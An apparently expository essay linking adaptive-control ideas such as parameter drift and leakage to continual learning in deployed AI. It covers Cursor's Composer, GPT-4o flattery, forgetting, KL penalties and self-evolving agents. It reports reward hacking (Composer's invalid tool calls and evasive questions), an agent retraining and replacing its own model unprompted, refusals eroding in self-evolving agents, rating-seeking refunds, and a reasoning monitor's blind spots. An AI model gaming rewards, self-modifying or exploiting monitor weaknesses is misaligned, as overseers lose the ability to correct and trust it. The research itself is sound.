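The average must include only actions that the current model took. Once an update changes the weights, the old data come from a previous model, so Cursor releases the new version to collect fresh data. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

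The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. The main benefit was fewer interruptions. If programmers had accepted a quarter of the old model's suggestions, for example, they would reject 28% fewer suggestions with the new one.

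An acceptance shows that the code looked right to the programmer at that moment, so a suggestion with a well-hidden bug gets the same reward as a correct one.

### Composer and two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer is Cursor's agent for longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor can simulate a programmer's computer quite well, but that simulating the programmer is much harder. Training on live use avoids this problem. The reward is noisy, so the method needs large batches of data, and each five-hour cycle uses billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Most feedback arrives within an hour of an edit.

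Cursor's tests before each release include its own benchmark, CursorBench. In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, live training produced modest gains. It increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%, and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and response delays by 10.3%.

Jackson and colleagues also describe two exploits. Composer acts by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure $-1$. On a task where the model succeeds 20% of the time, trying scores $-0.6$ on average, while an invalid call brings no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

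The other exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer learned to put off risky ones by asking the user a clarifying question, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. Some of these questions were useful, but the reward never began to favour editing again, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

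Both exploits let Composer score zero instead of risking a negative score. Tab can also score zero by showing nothing, but Cursor intended this and chose the rewards to set the threshold at 25%.

Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are more likely in live training but also more likely to be caught. A simulation records a higher score for a model that cheats, whereas real users object when their work isn't done. They reason that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. This argument is plausible for broken tool calls, which leave the user with an unfinished task, but much weaker for flattery, because GPT-4o's test users liked it. Exploits also occur in simulated training, as Cursor found when it trained Composer 2.5 on many synthetic tasks.

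### How far the comparison with parameter drift holds

The table shows what each company measured and how long a failure could stay hidden. The longer delays for Cursor's models are estimates based on how software faults usually surface, since Cursor reported no such cases.

| Model | Measured signal | What it stands for | Delay before harm shows | Who can stop the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ratings; in A/B tests also preferences and usage | Whether the answer helped | Days for obvious flattery, weeks or months for serious harm | OpenAI's staff, before release or by rollback |
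| Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Whether the code was useful | Seconds for a distracting suggestion, perhaps months for a hidden bug | Cursor's staff; a programmer can only reject suggestions |
| Composer | Users' responses and the agent's edits | Whether the agent did the task well | About an hour for an obvious failure, perhaps months for poor design | Cursor's staff, through tests before release and monitoring afterwards |

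GPT-4o's ratings looked good while its answers became less honest, much as the tracking error looks good during parameter drift. Composer's clarifying questions are an even closer match, because its reward could only push it towards more questions, just as the update in the drift example could only raise the gain.

A measure of quality, such as the share of edits that stay in the code, could even have improved as Composer edited less. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and 95% of the edits on them stay, compared with 55% on the hard half. An agent that attempts every task scores 75%, while one that answers every hard request with a question scores 95% but does only half the work. Detecting this problem requires counting the edits as well.

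Frequent updates also allow small losses to build up. If a test compares each version only with the previous one and misses drops smaller than 1%, a quality that falls by 0.1% per version will pass every time. After 100 versions, or about three weeks at Composer's pace, it will have fallen by almost 10%. Also comparing each version with a fixed older version would reveal the loss.

The comparison with drift is much weaker for GPT-4o in other respects. An adaptive controller changes its parameters without human approval, but people at OpenAI approved each update. They had weeks between releases, a set of tests and a warning from colleagues. The time-scale separation between updates helped little, because the staff based their decision on the same kind of signal that had skewed the training.

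The target was also wrong. A drifting controller has the right target, and its parameters would settle without the disturbance. Even perfectly accurate ratings would have rewarded flattery, because users really did prefer it. A better comparison is a cruise control whose speedometer reads 10 km/h too low. The better it learns, the more precisely it holds the car 10 km/h above the set speed. A dead zone or more varied driving would not help, because the driver needs another instrument to reveal the error. OpenAI likewise lacked a test for flattery, though its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

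### A verbal habit that spread between models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains a slower failure, in which its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The reward in this case was for a style of writing and did not come from users' ratings. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. The increase did not seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after launching GPT-5.4 months later.

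Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, and OpenAI had trained its models with a reward for playful language in that style. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward was higher for answers with creature words than for other answers to the same task. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per answer as the rest.

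The habit also grew in answers given without the Nerdy personality. Rewarding a phrase in one setting can make it more common in others, and OpenAI had used some of its models' own answers as training examples. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its coding tool. The habit was harmless, but this case was closer to a control loop than the GPT-4o update was, because answers from one model helped to train the next, and the delay in that loop let the habit outlast the reward that caused it.

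Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports on a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Almost half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to agree with users was one of three that got worse. The worsening alone doesn't show that training on users' reactions caused it.

Companies can also use reactions as a warning without training on them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has AI models search past conversations for points where the user's mood gets worse, then judge whether ChatGPT was at fault. Such conversations are about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec. In one, ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. OpenAI does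 not use mood as a training target, so the model gets no reward for making people sound happier. The search is probably worst at catching flattery, because someone who enjoys being told they are a genius may show no drop in mood.

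## Neural networks trained indefinitely: forgetting and loss of plasticity

Most of the failures at OpenAI and Cursor came from misleading feedback. A neural network can also get worse when its feedback is accurate, because training keeps changing its weights. It can lose skills it already had (*forgetting*) or its ability to learn new ones (*loss of plasticity*).

### How a new task overwrites an old one

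Suppose a model with two weights outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ for the input $(x_1, x_2)$. It has learned to output 1 for the input $(1, 0)$, with weights $(1, 0)$. A new task requires the output 3 for the input $(1, 1)$, where the model currently outputs 1. Gradient descent on the new task raises both weights equally and stops at $(2, 1)$. The output for the new input is then correct, but the output for the old input has changed from 1 to 2.

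The weights $(1, 2)$ would have suited both tasks, but the new data determine only the sum of the weights. A controller in steady operation has the same problem when its measurements reveal only the ratio of two parameters. In general, a training step of size $\gamma$ on a new input with error $e$ changes the answer to an old input by

$$-\gamma\, e\; x_{\text{new}}\cdot x_{\text{old}},$$

so the new task disturbs the old one only if their inputs overlap.

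### Two thousand image tasks

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, studied the other failure with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired its 1,000 classes to make two-way tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained a network with 250 passes through 1,200 images, tested it on 200 others, and moved on to the next pair. The tasks did not get harder over time, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

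An ordinary network got up to 88% right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it scored close to or below a simple linear classifier, whatever the learning rate. In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt, although nothing in its surroundings had changed.

Three changes inside the networks accompanied the decline. Some units died, meaning they output zero for every input. The gradient for the weights leading into such a unit is zero, so training cannot revive it, just as a wrong estimate in a controller stays wrong while its input is zero. In a test with handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 tasks. The remaining units became more redundant, and the weights grew.

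Large weights are a problem because they make learning sensitive to the step size. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. The pairs $(1, 2)$ and $(0.1, 20)$ give identical answers, but for an input of 1, each training step multiplies a small error by about

$$1 - \gamma(a^2 + b^2).$$

With $\gamma = 0.01$, this is 0.95 for the first pair and $-3$ for the second, so the same learning rule corrects one network and destabilises the other. Smaller steps would prevent the instability but also slow learning in the rest of the network.

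These three changes do not fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training, increased the loss of plasticity without making any of the three noticeably worse. Adam, the optimiser many developers use by default, made plasticity loss much worse.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, resets units that contribute little. It scores each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps. It occasionally gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb the network's output. New units are exempt from resetting for a while because their score starts at zero. In one network, the method replaced a unit in the 512-unit last layer about once every 200 updates.

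With this method, the network performed well throughout the 5,000-task experiment. In a test that added image classes five at a time, an ordinary network was by the end 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100 classes, and the resets removed that gap. A penalty on large weights also worked on the ImageNet pairs, but only partly on the handwritten digits.

### Loss of plasticity in language models

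These networks were small, and a similar study of large language models would have been too expensive. In *Can Scale Save Us from Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) studied smaller language models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting vocabulary tables). They trained the models on eight languages in rotation, switching after every 5 billion tokens. After each round they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and measured how quickly the copy learned.

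The two smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese straight after the first round, while the 83-million-parameter model improved for seven rounds before it declined. The effect was small enough that differences between the languages often hid it. For a model with $P$ parameters, the decline began after roughly

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

language blocks of 5 billion tokens. Ten times as many parameters therefore delay it by a factor of only 6.7.

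Suppose a company trains on 5 billion tokens every five hours, which may be close to the pace of Cursor's Composer. By this formula, a model with a billion parameters would begin to decline after 75 days, and one with a trillion after 62 years. The formula may not hold for a model 3,000 times as large as any in the experiment, or for training on rewards. But it suggests that the largest models could train for a long time before they begin to decline.

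Sudden changes of task seem to speed up loss of plasticity but not to be necessary for it. Three of the smaller models also declined when trained on a fixed mixture of all eight languages, but the largest of the three took 475 billion tokens to fall below its first result, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), a small network went from perfect training accuracy to random guessing after 50 tasks with abrupt changes between them, whereas gradual change caused only minor loss. This fits control engineers' preference for plants that change slowly.

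Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no single cause of the loss of plasticity. In one layer of a 106-million-parameter model, nearly 80% of the units had become almost inactive. But a 12-million-parameter model kept getting worse after its fifth round, even though the number of inactive units had stopped rising.

Fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on new data, is usually much shorter. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a half-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming and question answering in turn. The later tasks were only slightly harder to learn. For models that companies retrain a few times, forgetting is probably a more pressing problem than loss of plasticity.

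### A pull towards the starting weights

One remedy for forgetting is to penalise the distance from the starting weights $\theta_0$. If $L(\theta)$ is the loss on the new task, training minimises $L(\theta) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}|\theta - \theta_0|^2$, and each step of gradient descent becomes

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \gamma\nabla L(\theta_k) - \gamma\lambda(\theta_k - \theta_0).$$

The last term is exactly leakage (sigma-modification) with $\theta_0$ as its target.

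In the two-weight model, squared loss and $\lambda = 2$ give the weights $(1.5, 0.5)$. With the penalty, the old answer is 1.5 instead of 2, but the new answer is 2 instead of 3. The penalty halves the forgetting by halving the learning, because it resists movement equally in all directions.

The measured benefit can be small. *PRISM* (2026) reports that this penalty reduced a measure of forgetting in Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model, from 0.815 to 0.763 on five other benchmarks. The model also learned the new task slightly better. But the 6% reduction in forgetting is not much larger than the variation between runs.

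The value towards which the weights are pulled matters a great deal. Pulling them towards zero helped Dohare and colleagues' networks keep learning, but it increased forgetting in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), where a network learned a whole image and then trained further on parts of it. This was probably because the easiest way to shrink the weights was by degrading the part of the image missing from the current data.

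*Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) describes pulling a network's weights towards their random initial values, which reduced the loss of plasticity. The experiments combined this with *elastic weight consolidation*, which penalises changes to each weight according to how much old tasks depend on it. The network then learned new tasks well but forgot more than with elastic weight consolidation alone. Random weights are a good starting point for learning but contain no skills, so pulling the network towards them cannot preserve the skills it has learned.

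Elastic weight consolidation works perfectly in the two-weight model because the old answer depends only on $w_1$. The method holds $w_1$ at 1 and lets $w_2$ rise to 2. In a large network, however, developers can only estimate which weights matter.

### Replaying old data

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. Training the two-weight model on both inputs together brings the weights to $(1, 2)$. The old example supplies the direction missing from the new data, as a stored measurement does in concurrent learning.

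A small amount of old data may be enough to limit forgetting. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found, as a rule of thumb, that a training mixture containing 1% original data protects a model's performance on that kind of data.

Many developers do not have the original data, because companies rarely publish it. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, used text that the model itself had generated before the new training began. They then penalised changes in the model's predictions on that text, using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*

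$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

This is zero if the distributions $p$ and $q$ are the same, and large if $p$ often chooses something that $q$ makes rare.

In one experiment, a tiny model learned to add, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, in that order. Without replay, learning each new skill erased the earlier ones, but replaying self-generated examples let the model keep all four. The divergence penalty also nearly eliminated forgetting when a billion-parameter Llama model learned Verilog, a language for designing chips.

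Replaying text from another model's training data made forgetting worse when the model trained on it in the ordinary way, probably because the model had to learn the unfamiliar text too. The divergence penalty worked well on the same text because it only requires the model's predictions to stay the same.

*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports results for a similar combination. Replaying approximate substitutes for the original data reduced forgetting about threefold, and adding a small divergence penalty reduced it more than sevenfold. The models learned the new tasks as well as with ordinary fine-tuning.

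Replay cannot help a model that lacks the capacity to fit both the old and the new data. If the two-weight model must also output 0 for the input $(0, 1)$, no pair of weights satisfies all three requirements. Marek and colleagues saw this in a 6-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish. Improving its Spanish made its English somewhat worse, even with the penalty.

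Replay can also preserve mistakes and outdated facts, just as stored measurements mislead a controller after its plant changes. When a model generates its own replay data, each version may pass its errors to the next, as in model collapse. Four small tasks are too few to show whether this happens.

### Limits on where the weights may go

Projection can keep the weights inside a ball of radius $r$ around their starting values. If an ordinary training step ends outside the ball, the rule moves the weights back to the nearest point in it:

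$$\theta \leftarrow \theta_0 + r\,\frac{\theta - \theta_0}{|\theta - \theta_0|}.$$

A ball of radius 0.71 gives the two-weight model the same weights as the penalty did, $(1.5, 0.5)$, and so the same compromise.

A subspace is a better choice if it excludes the right directions. If every update must be perpendicular to the old input $(1, 0)$, only $w_2$ can change, and training ends at $(1, 2)$. *Beyond Retention* (2026) explains that this is hard to do exactly in a large language model because the matrices that describe the old tasks' directions are too big to compute and store.

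*OPLoRA* (2025) avoids the need for old data by protecting the directions in which each weight matrix acts most strongly. The method builds on LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune a model by adding a product of two small matrices, $BA$, to each large one. It changes the update to

$$\Delta W = P_L\,BA\,P_R,$$

where $P_L$ and $P_R$ remove everything along the protected output and input directions. The matrix then treats an input made up only of protected directions exactly as before. But an old skill may depend on weaker directions, which remain free to change.

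*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) shows that the constraint must apply to the change actually made to the weights. Suppose the protected direction is $(1, 2)$ and the projected gradient is $(2, -1)$, which is perpendicular to it. An optimiser such as Adam rescales each weight's step separately and may turn this into $(1, -1)$, which is no longer perpendicular to the protected direction.

LoRA on its own also restricts updates, but it isn't designed to protect old skills, and results vary. In *CapTrack* (2026), Llama models that trained on legal text with larger LoRA matrices or higher learning rates learned more and forgot more. In one of Marek and colleagues' experiments, training with LoRA taught the model less than ordinary fine-tuning did and caused more forgetting. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) reports severe forgetting with both LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning.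 In the same paper, updating only a few entries in a special memory layer taught the model the new facts with much less forgetting.

Frozen weights don't remove the trade-off, since Chen and colleagues found it in agents that rewrite only their own instructions and memory.

### Why distance between weights is a poor guide

Methods that penalize weights or confine them to a ball assume that a network forgets more the further its weights move. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this on a small network trained first to classify pictures of clothing and then to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. The divergence between the old and new models' outputs, measured only on the new task, explained 96%, and it explained 71% in their experiments with language models.

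Shenfeld and colleagues had started from the observation that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful answers, causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on answers from elsewhere. Suppose a model gives three different correct answers with probabilities 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and a wrong one otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers doubles these probabilities, which is a divergence of $\log 2 \approx 0.7$ from the original. Fine-tuning the model to always give the third answer makes it just as accurate, but the divergence is $\log 20 \approx 3$. When they gave the small network training labels chosen to minimise divergence, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

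This cannot be a general law. In the two-weight model, the weights $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ give the same answer on the new task, so they have the same divergence there, yet only one of them has forgotten the old task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of just 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across its models and datasets, although it estimated divergence from only 100 examples. Divergence on the new task is still a useful warning sign, because developers can measure it without old data.

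### What a divergence penalty leaves open

Developers often add a divergence penalty to reinforcement learning to keep a model close to its original behaviour. Suppose that in some situation the model can take a harmful action or a harmless one. The original model chooses the harmful one with probability $q = 0.001$, but a flaw in the reward gives it an advantage of 1. If $p$ is the new probability and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, training maximises

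$$p - \beta\left[p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right].$$

Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\;e^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the harmful action rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Its probability goes from 0.001 to 0.96.

A heavier penalty would prevent this. At $\beta = 0.5$, the probability stays below 0.01. But the formula has no term for harm, so the same penalty would suppress a rare, useful action just as much.

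The average divergence may also look harmless. The divergence is 6.4 in this situation, but if the situation arises in one conversation in 1,000 and nothing else changes, the average is 0.0064. A model that used to open half its conversations with "Hi" and half with "Hello" would reach the same average by using "Hi" 56% of the time. The penalty limits how far behaviour moves on average, regardless of the effects of that change.

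Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe the penalty as "agnostic to the type of behavior change", and their results fit the calculation. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on subtly harmful medical advice. Without a penalty, the model gave harmful answers to 52% of medical questions and 20% of unrelated ones. The divergence penalty cut these rates to 36% and 1.6%, so it was much more effective against harm that the training data did not directly teach.

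The penalty also blocked some legitimate learning. On algebra problems with the operators' meanings swapped, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while fine-tuning with the penalty reached at most 1%. The penalty did no damage on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, so the algebra may be an extreme case.

Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results from a form of replay. They mixed in 5% ordinary, safe examples, choosing ones that models with harmful tendencies predicted badly. The model then learned the swapped algebra normally, and its harmful answers to unrelated questions fell to 1.5%. Its harmful answers to medical questions stayed at 52%, because the replayed examples did not contradict the medical advice it was learning.

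## Agents that rewrite their own memory, instructions and tools

Many agents that learn with fixed weights do so in two steps. After a task, the agent reads the record of what it did and any feedback, and writes down a lesson. It then saves the lesson as an instruction, a memory or a tool for later use. For example, if a user complains that an insurance form lacked a membership number, the agent may save the rule "always include the membership number". The same model then receives this extra line of text with each request.

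Saved text has no built-in leakage. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, planted preferences in agents and found that the preferences had not faded after ten turns.

### A coding agent that refused less often

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that change their own weights, memory, tools or workflow. The clearest example of an agent changing its memory is SE-Agent, a coding agent that ran on a large open model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. It went through three rounds of practice on real software problems and saved strategies from its attempts. Its success rate on a set of 50 such problems rose from 46% to 60%.

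Shao and colleagues also gave the agent 160 requests for malicious code, first without the saved strategies and then with them. The refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, the agent neither refused nor fully complied with the remaining 25% of requests.

The saved strategies may not be the only reason for this fall, because the prompts also differed. The first only called the model a helpful coding assistant, while the second also encouraged it to use lessons from earlier successes to complete the current task. That encouragement might weaken refusals even with an empty memory. A test with the second prompt's wording but no saved strategies would have separated the two effects.

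One repair that Shao and colleagues tried suggests that the wording does matter. They added a line telling the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently. With the same memories, refusals rose to 66.9% and successful attacks fell to 13.1%, while the agent still solved 60% of the software problems. But the refusal rate had fallen by 45 percentage points, and the added line recovered only 12.5 of them.

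### Better scores and weaker safeguards

Absolute-Zero changes a model's weights by having the model invent coding problems, solve them and train on the results. Four models trained this way scored 10 to 24 points higher on a mathematics test, but their rate of safe answers to 400 harmful requests fell by 4.5 to 7.8 points. Shao and colleagues repeated the training on two models, tested them every ten steps and found that safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

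This resembles parameter drift, since performance on the task improves while something the task doesn't measure gets worse. But it can happen without any disturbance. Shao and colleagues checked the training problems and solutions for one model and found nothing harmful in them. Ordinary coding problems give a model no practice in refusing, so nothing in the data preserves its refusals. Similarly, in Anderson's example of bursting, constant signals left one combination of the estimates unconstrained.

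Supervised training on the same correct solutions reduced safety more than learning from rewards did, leaving 52.25% of answers safe compared with 63.5%. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. A short round of safety training afterwards raised another model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original 64%.

Agents may also start such training themselves. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes a coding agent that, during routine maintenance, retrained and replaced the model it ran on without being told to.

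For the workflow route, a program spent 20 rounds searching for the best way to organise a model's work on coding problems. It settled on generating three solutions and having the model choose among them. The refusal rate for malicious requests then fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the model itself had not changed. Simple arithmetic can account for most of this. If each attempt refuses with probability 0.363 and the final choice always favours code over a refusal, the system refuses only when all three attempts do:

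$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048.$$

Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so the close match is partly luck. Still, a step that picks the most detailed answer will tend to discard refusals. Adding an instruction at this step to avoid unsafe solutions raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

The evidence on tools is harder to interpret. In 25 tests, agents could write a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it where security mattered. On average across eight models, 65.5% of the results were unsafe. But Shao and colleagues did not compare these agents with agents that wrote a new tool each time, so the figure doesn't show that saving tools made them less safe. The agents were also poor at spotting malicious code in tools from the internet. The best model rejected only 7.3% of these tools, or 69% when explicitly told to check for danger.

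### Rules that spread to the wrong tasks

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each learning agent with an otherwise identical agent that could not save anything. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional woman, with access to 89 files of her emails, appointments, finances, health records and other data. Depending on the test, a learning agent could change its standing instructions, how it handled memory, or its tools and skills.

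The benchmark has 48 task sequences, one for each combination of these three surfaces, four areas of life and four kinds of harm. The harms are disclosing private information, carrying information or rules into the wrong context, presenting guesses as facts, and skipping safeguards such as authorisation. Each sequence has five tasks that the agent can learn from, followed by five safety tests with learning switched off. Running every sequence on three models gives 720 safety tests for each type of agent.

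The learning agents completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for their partners. Completion improved in eight of the nine combinations of model and surface, by 2.5 to 33.8 points. The exception was Kimi K2.5 with tools and skills, which fell by 12.5 points because its new tools were less useful outside the tasks it had made them for.

The learning agents also failed 316 of the 720 safety tests (43.9%), while their partners failed none. Kimi K2.5 failed 60.8% of its tests, Grok 4.3 failed 40.8% and GPT 5.6 Luna failed 30.0%. The failure rate was highest for tools and skills, at 55.8%, compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory.

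The benchmark's procedure searches for failures, so these rates don't estimate how often agents fail in everyday use. For each sequence, it starts with 12 possible safety tests and keeps five that the non-learning partner passes. It then rewrites each test up to five times to find a version that the learning agent fails and the partner passes. The partners have a perfect record because the procedure selects tests they pass.

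A fairer comparison includes every version that the search tried. Over 3,435 attempts each, the learning agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and their partners 833 times (24%). Learning still made failures about a third more common. Even this comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since the search was meant to find tasks on which the learning agents would do worse.

The saved rules are perhaps more informative than the rates. Grok 4.3 saved a permanent instruction to include complete membership numbers in all insurance and benefits paperwork. In a later test, it was asked to write a casual message telling a friend that the user might be late for dinner. The message included the user's membership numbers, bank account number and salary. The request called for membership numbers and banking details, so the saved rule was not the only influence on the agent, but its partner stayed safe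 when given the same request. In another sequence, GPT 5.6 Luna wrote a trip-planning tool that hid booking references only if the caller asked it to.

These failures resemble the cruise control that learned its parameters at 100 km/h and supplied the wrong throttle at 50. The rule worked in the situations where the agent learned it, but those situations gave no evidence of where it would fail. Unlike a controller's gain, though, a written rule can include the conditions under which it applies. "Include membership numbers on forms for the insurer" would have been just as useful for the paperwork and would not have applied to a dinner message.

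### Monitoring the agents' reasoning

Das and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could catch unsafe answers by reading the reasoning that Kimi K2.5 writes before it answers. The agent without learning kept risky information in its planned answer in 27.9% of cases, compared with 52.5% for the learning agent.

The monitor first uses a statistical classifier to find suspicious patterns, such as a risky detail that enters the plan and stays there. A language model then checks whether the problem remains in the final plan. On 192 held-out test cases, the monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful answers (70.9%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones (9.7%).

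In everyday use, most of the monitor's alarms would probably be false, because harmful answers should be much rarer than in this test. If 10 answers in 1,000 were harmful, the monitor would catch about 7 of them and also flag about 96 safe answers, assuming the same detection and false-alarm rates as in the test. That may be acceptable if each alarm only triggers a second automatic check, but less so if a person has to review every one.

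The monitor caught about 90% of harmful answers that followed changes to instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those that followed changes to tools. An agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside a tool it calls. The monitor also needs access to the agent's full reasoning, which Das and colleagues could not get for the other two models.

### What survives a change of task

Chen and colleagues tested whether agents keep what they have learned when their work changes. They gave Gemini 3.6 Flash four streams of tasks in blocks of 50, without telling it when a new block began. In the first stream, only the topic changed, as the agent moved from one database to another. In the second, the tools stayed the same but the correct way of working changed. The third moved between unrelated domains, from running simulated science experiments to calling software tools to querying a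 database. The fourth combined all three kinds of change.

The paper compares three methods of learning. ReasoningBank saves lessons from each task and retrieves the lesson whose original request is most similar to the new one. GEPA rewrites a single set of instructions that applies to every task. Meta-Harness can edit instructions, memory, skills and code, and keeps an edit only if it improves accuracy on the current kind of task.

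The table shows the average gain in accuracy over the original agent, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is the gain on each kind of task just after its block, and the second is for the same tasks at the end of the stream.

| What changes | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.7 → 0.3 | 1.7 → −1.7 | −2.0 → −1.5 |
| Way of working | 8.5 → 4.5 | 11.0 → 4.5 | 3.8 → 4.8 |
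| Domain | 1.1 → 2.6 | 4.7 → 6.2 | 4.2 → 1.6 |
| All three | 3.1 → 2.8 | 7.5 → 5.8 | 2.9 → 0.8 |

The methods kept between 60% and 76% of their gains, averaged over the four streams. GEPA had both the largest gain and the largest loss. Differences of a point or two may be due to chance, since most scores come from only 50 test tasks per kind.

The largest losses occurred when similar requests needed opposite behaviour. In the second stream, the first block contained requests with missing details, and the agent had to learn to ask for them. The second block contained complete requests and penalised unnecessary questions. With GEPA, the agent initially asked a question on about 5% of incomplete requests. This share rose to 29.8% in the first block, then fell to 11.2% in the second. The agent's accuracy gain on incomplete requests fell from 15.5 points to 2.5.

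The rule "ask only if a detail is missing" would have suited both blocks, just as one pair of weights would have suited both tasks in the two-weight network. ReasoningBank doesn't overwrite its lessons, but the two kinds of request looked so alike that by the end, it retrieved a lesson from the wrong block for 52% of incomplete requests.

Learning could also harm the agent's performance on tasks it had not yet met. After two blocks of database work in the combined stream, the agent's instructions from GEPA were to explore and test before answering. When Chen and colleagues then tried this agent on requests with missing details, its accuracy was 6.8 points lower than the original agent's, because it explored instead of asking for them.

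Persistent excitation lets a controller learn all its parameters, and more varied data might similarly prevent these losses. Chen and colleagues tested this by shuffling the four kinds of task in the combined stream. Meta-Harness's final gain rose from 0.8 to 1.9 points, but ReasoningBank's fell from 2.8 to 2.3 and GEPA's from 5.8 to 0.9. GEPA had to fit rules for all the tasks into one set of instructions, and rules for other tasks crowded out the database rules. An agent can learn from varied data which rules it needs, but it must also keep those rules and apply each one only where it belongs.

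### One refund and a lasting habit

The most abrupt change in these studies occurred in a simulated customer-service agent. Shao and colleagues ran it for 100 rounds, with another copy of the same model playing the customers, and gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

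One event can have this effect when an agent always chooses the action with the best success rate in its memory. Suppose explaining the company's policy has satisfied 8 of 10 customers, a rate of 80%. If the first refund satisfies its customer, refunds have a rate of 100% and the agent switches to them.

Adding two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to each record makes the agent more cautious. Explanations then score 10/14, or 71%, and refunds 3/5, or 60%. But if customers always like refunds, the fourth refund raises their score to 75% and the agent switches to refunds anyway. The correction helps when the first result was lucky, but not when customers consistently rate the wrong action higher.

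Shao and colleagues found the same tendency in 40 tests. They wrote the agent's memories for each test themselves, with three past successes and three past failures. In one run, GPT-5 made an unsafe choice in 14 of the tests and Gemini-2.5-Pro in 39, but neither did so without the memories. One agent issued a refund to a customer who had only asked about the exchange policy. These models are now more than a year old, and the memories were deliberately misleading, so these results are a poor guide to how often current agents do this.

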